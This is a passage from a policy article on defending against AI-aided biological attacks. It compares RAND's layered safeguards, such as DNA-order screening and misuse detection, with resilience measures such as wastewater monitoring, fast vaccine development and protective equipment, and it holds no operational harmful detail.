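In August 2026, RAND published a plan that tries to cover all these actors at once. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that the plan sorts possible attackers into six profiles, from a poorly equipped individual or small group to a state with science nearly as advanced as America's. RAND found that the actors who are easiest to block, such as ideologically driven groups, are often the hardest to deter, while the reverse is true of states.

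The plan's nine measures work by managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology.

Independent measures add up quickly. Nine measures that each stop 20% of attempts would together stop 87%. If only three of them work against a state, they would stop 49% of its attempts. The real figures would be lower because measures that rely on the same information, such as a customer's employer, tend to fail together.

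One proposal is to combine warning signs from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies. Open-weight models weaken this measure because nobody else sees the questions users ask them.

RAND's analysts say the hardest measures will take more than four years to build and that several would work less well if the United States acted alone. Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones within a year. So if a government starts on the hardest measures only after a dangerous capability appears in a closed model, it will finish years after that capability is free to download.

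### Resilience or chokepoints?

RAND's plan concentrates on preventing a release and considers only events about ten times as bad as COVID-19 or worse. Kaelber, who studies how viruses move between species, would put more of the effort into responding to outbreaks. He argues that current AI tools help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot design entirely new ones, so the main defence is the ability to stop pandemics of viruses we already know. He thinks stronger safeguards on chatbots would help less because the most important design tools are other kinds of model.

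Spending on resilience is useful whoever the attacker is, and even when there isn't one. Natural outbreaks will still happen, and accidents may become more common because AI is drawing more people into advanced biology. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points to hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but work at the margins of normal safety rules. Deterrence is irrelevant to them, and training and inspection would help more. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials and specialists, based on a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while several states and groups race to get similar weapons.

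Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, an outbreak found 20 days sooner is one-sixteenth the size. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a national monitoring system that sequences whatever genetic material is in wastewater, so it can detect pathogens nobody was looking for. A special fund would release emergency money automatically.

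Vaccines take longer. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues for mRNA vaccines, which instruct the body's cells to make a protective protein. Developers can design them as soon as they have a virus's genetic sequence, but testing the COVID-19 vaccines still required trials with tens of thousands of people. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would shorten testing by having major hospitals keep trial teams and contracts ready. They would also develop prototype vaccines in advance for the virus families that pose the greatest risk. Poorer countries would need help to pay for vaccines, and Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, says there is still no predictable way to finance a response on that scale.

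Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would be too late on its own. An unchecked outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a millionfold in that time, although in practice growth slows as people become immune or avoid one another. Protective equipment can reduce transmission before a vaccine exists. If each infected person infects two others, any combination of masks, ventilation and isolation that more than halves transmission will make the outbreak shrink.

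The main objection is that defence in biology is slower and more expensive than attack. Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* cites a RAND study that found five differences between attackers and defenders, four of which favour attackers. For example, a pathogen copies itself, but people have to make and deliver every dose of vaccine. The fifth difference favours defenders, who have more money and can work openly, but *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a summary of the study, warns that this advantage may shrink as the technology becomes cheaper. Resilience also helps much less against a poison that does not spread between people, because most victims would be exposed before anyone could respond.

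There is good reason to keep the chokepoints and also to invest in resilience. Screening DNA orders can stop a novice or a small group before anyone is hurt, but it does little against a state or a scientist with a legitimate reason to order. Monitoring, vaccines and protective equipment will cost far more and cannot prevent the first infections, but they limit the damage whoever is responsible. A government with little money should probably pay for screening first, because it is cheap, and then for early detection, because vaccines and protective equipment work better with more warning.

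It is unclear who would make that choice in the United States. The February article in War on the Rocks notes that the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy divides its five goals among fifteen agencies. The health department leads on pandemics and the Defense Department on weapons, and no single body decides how much each threat should get.
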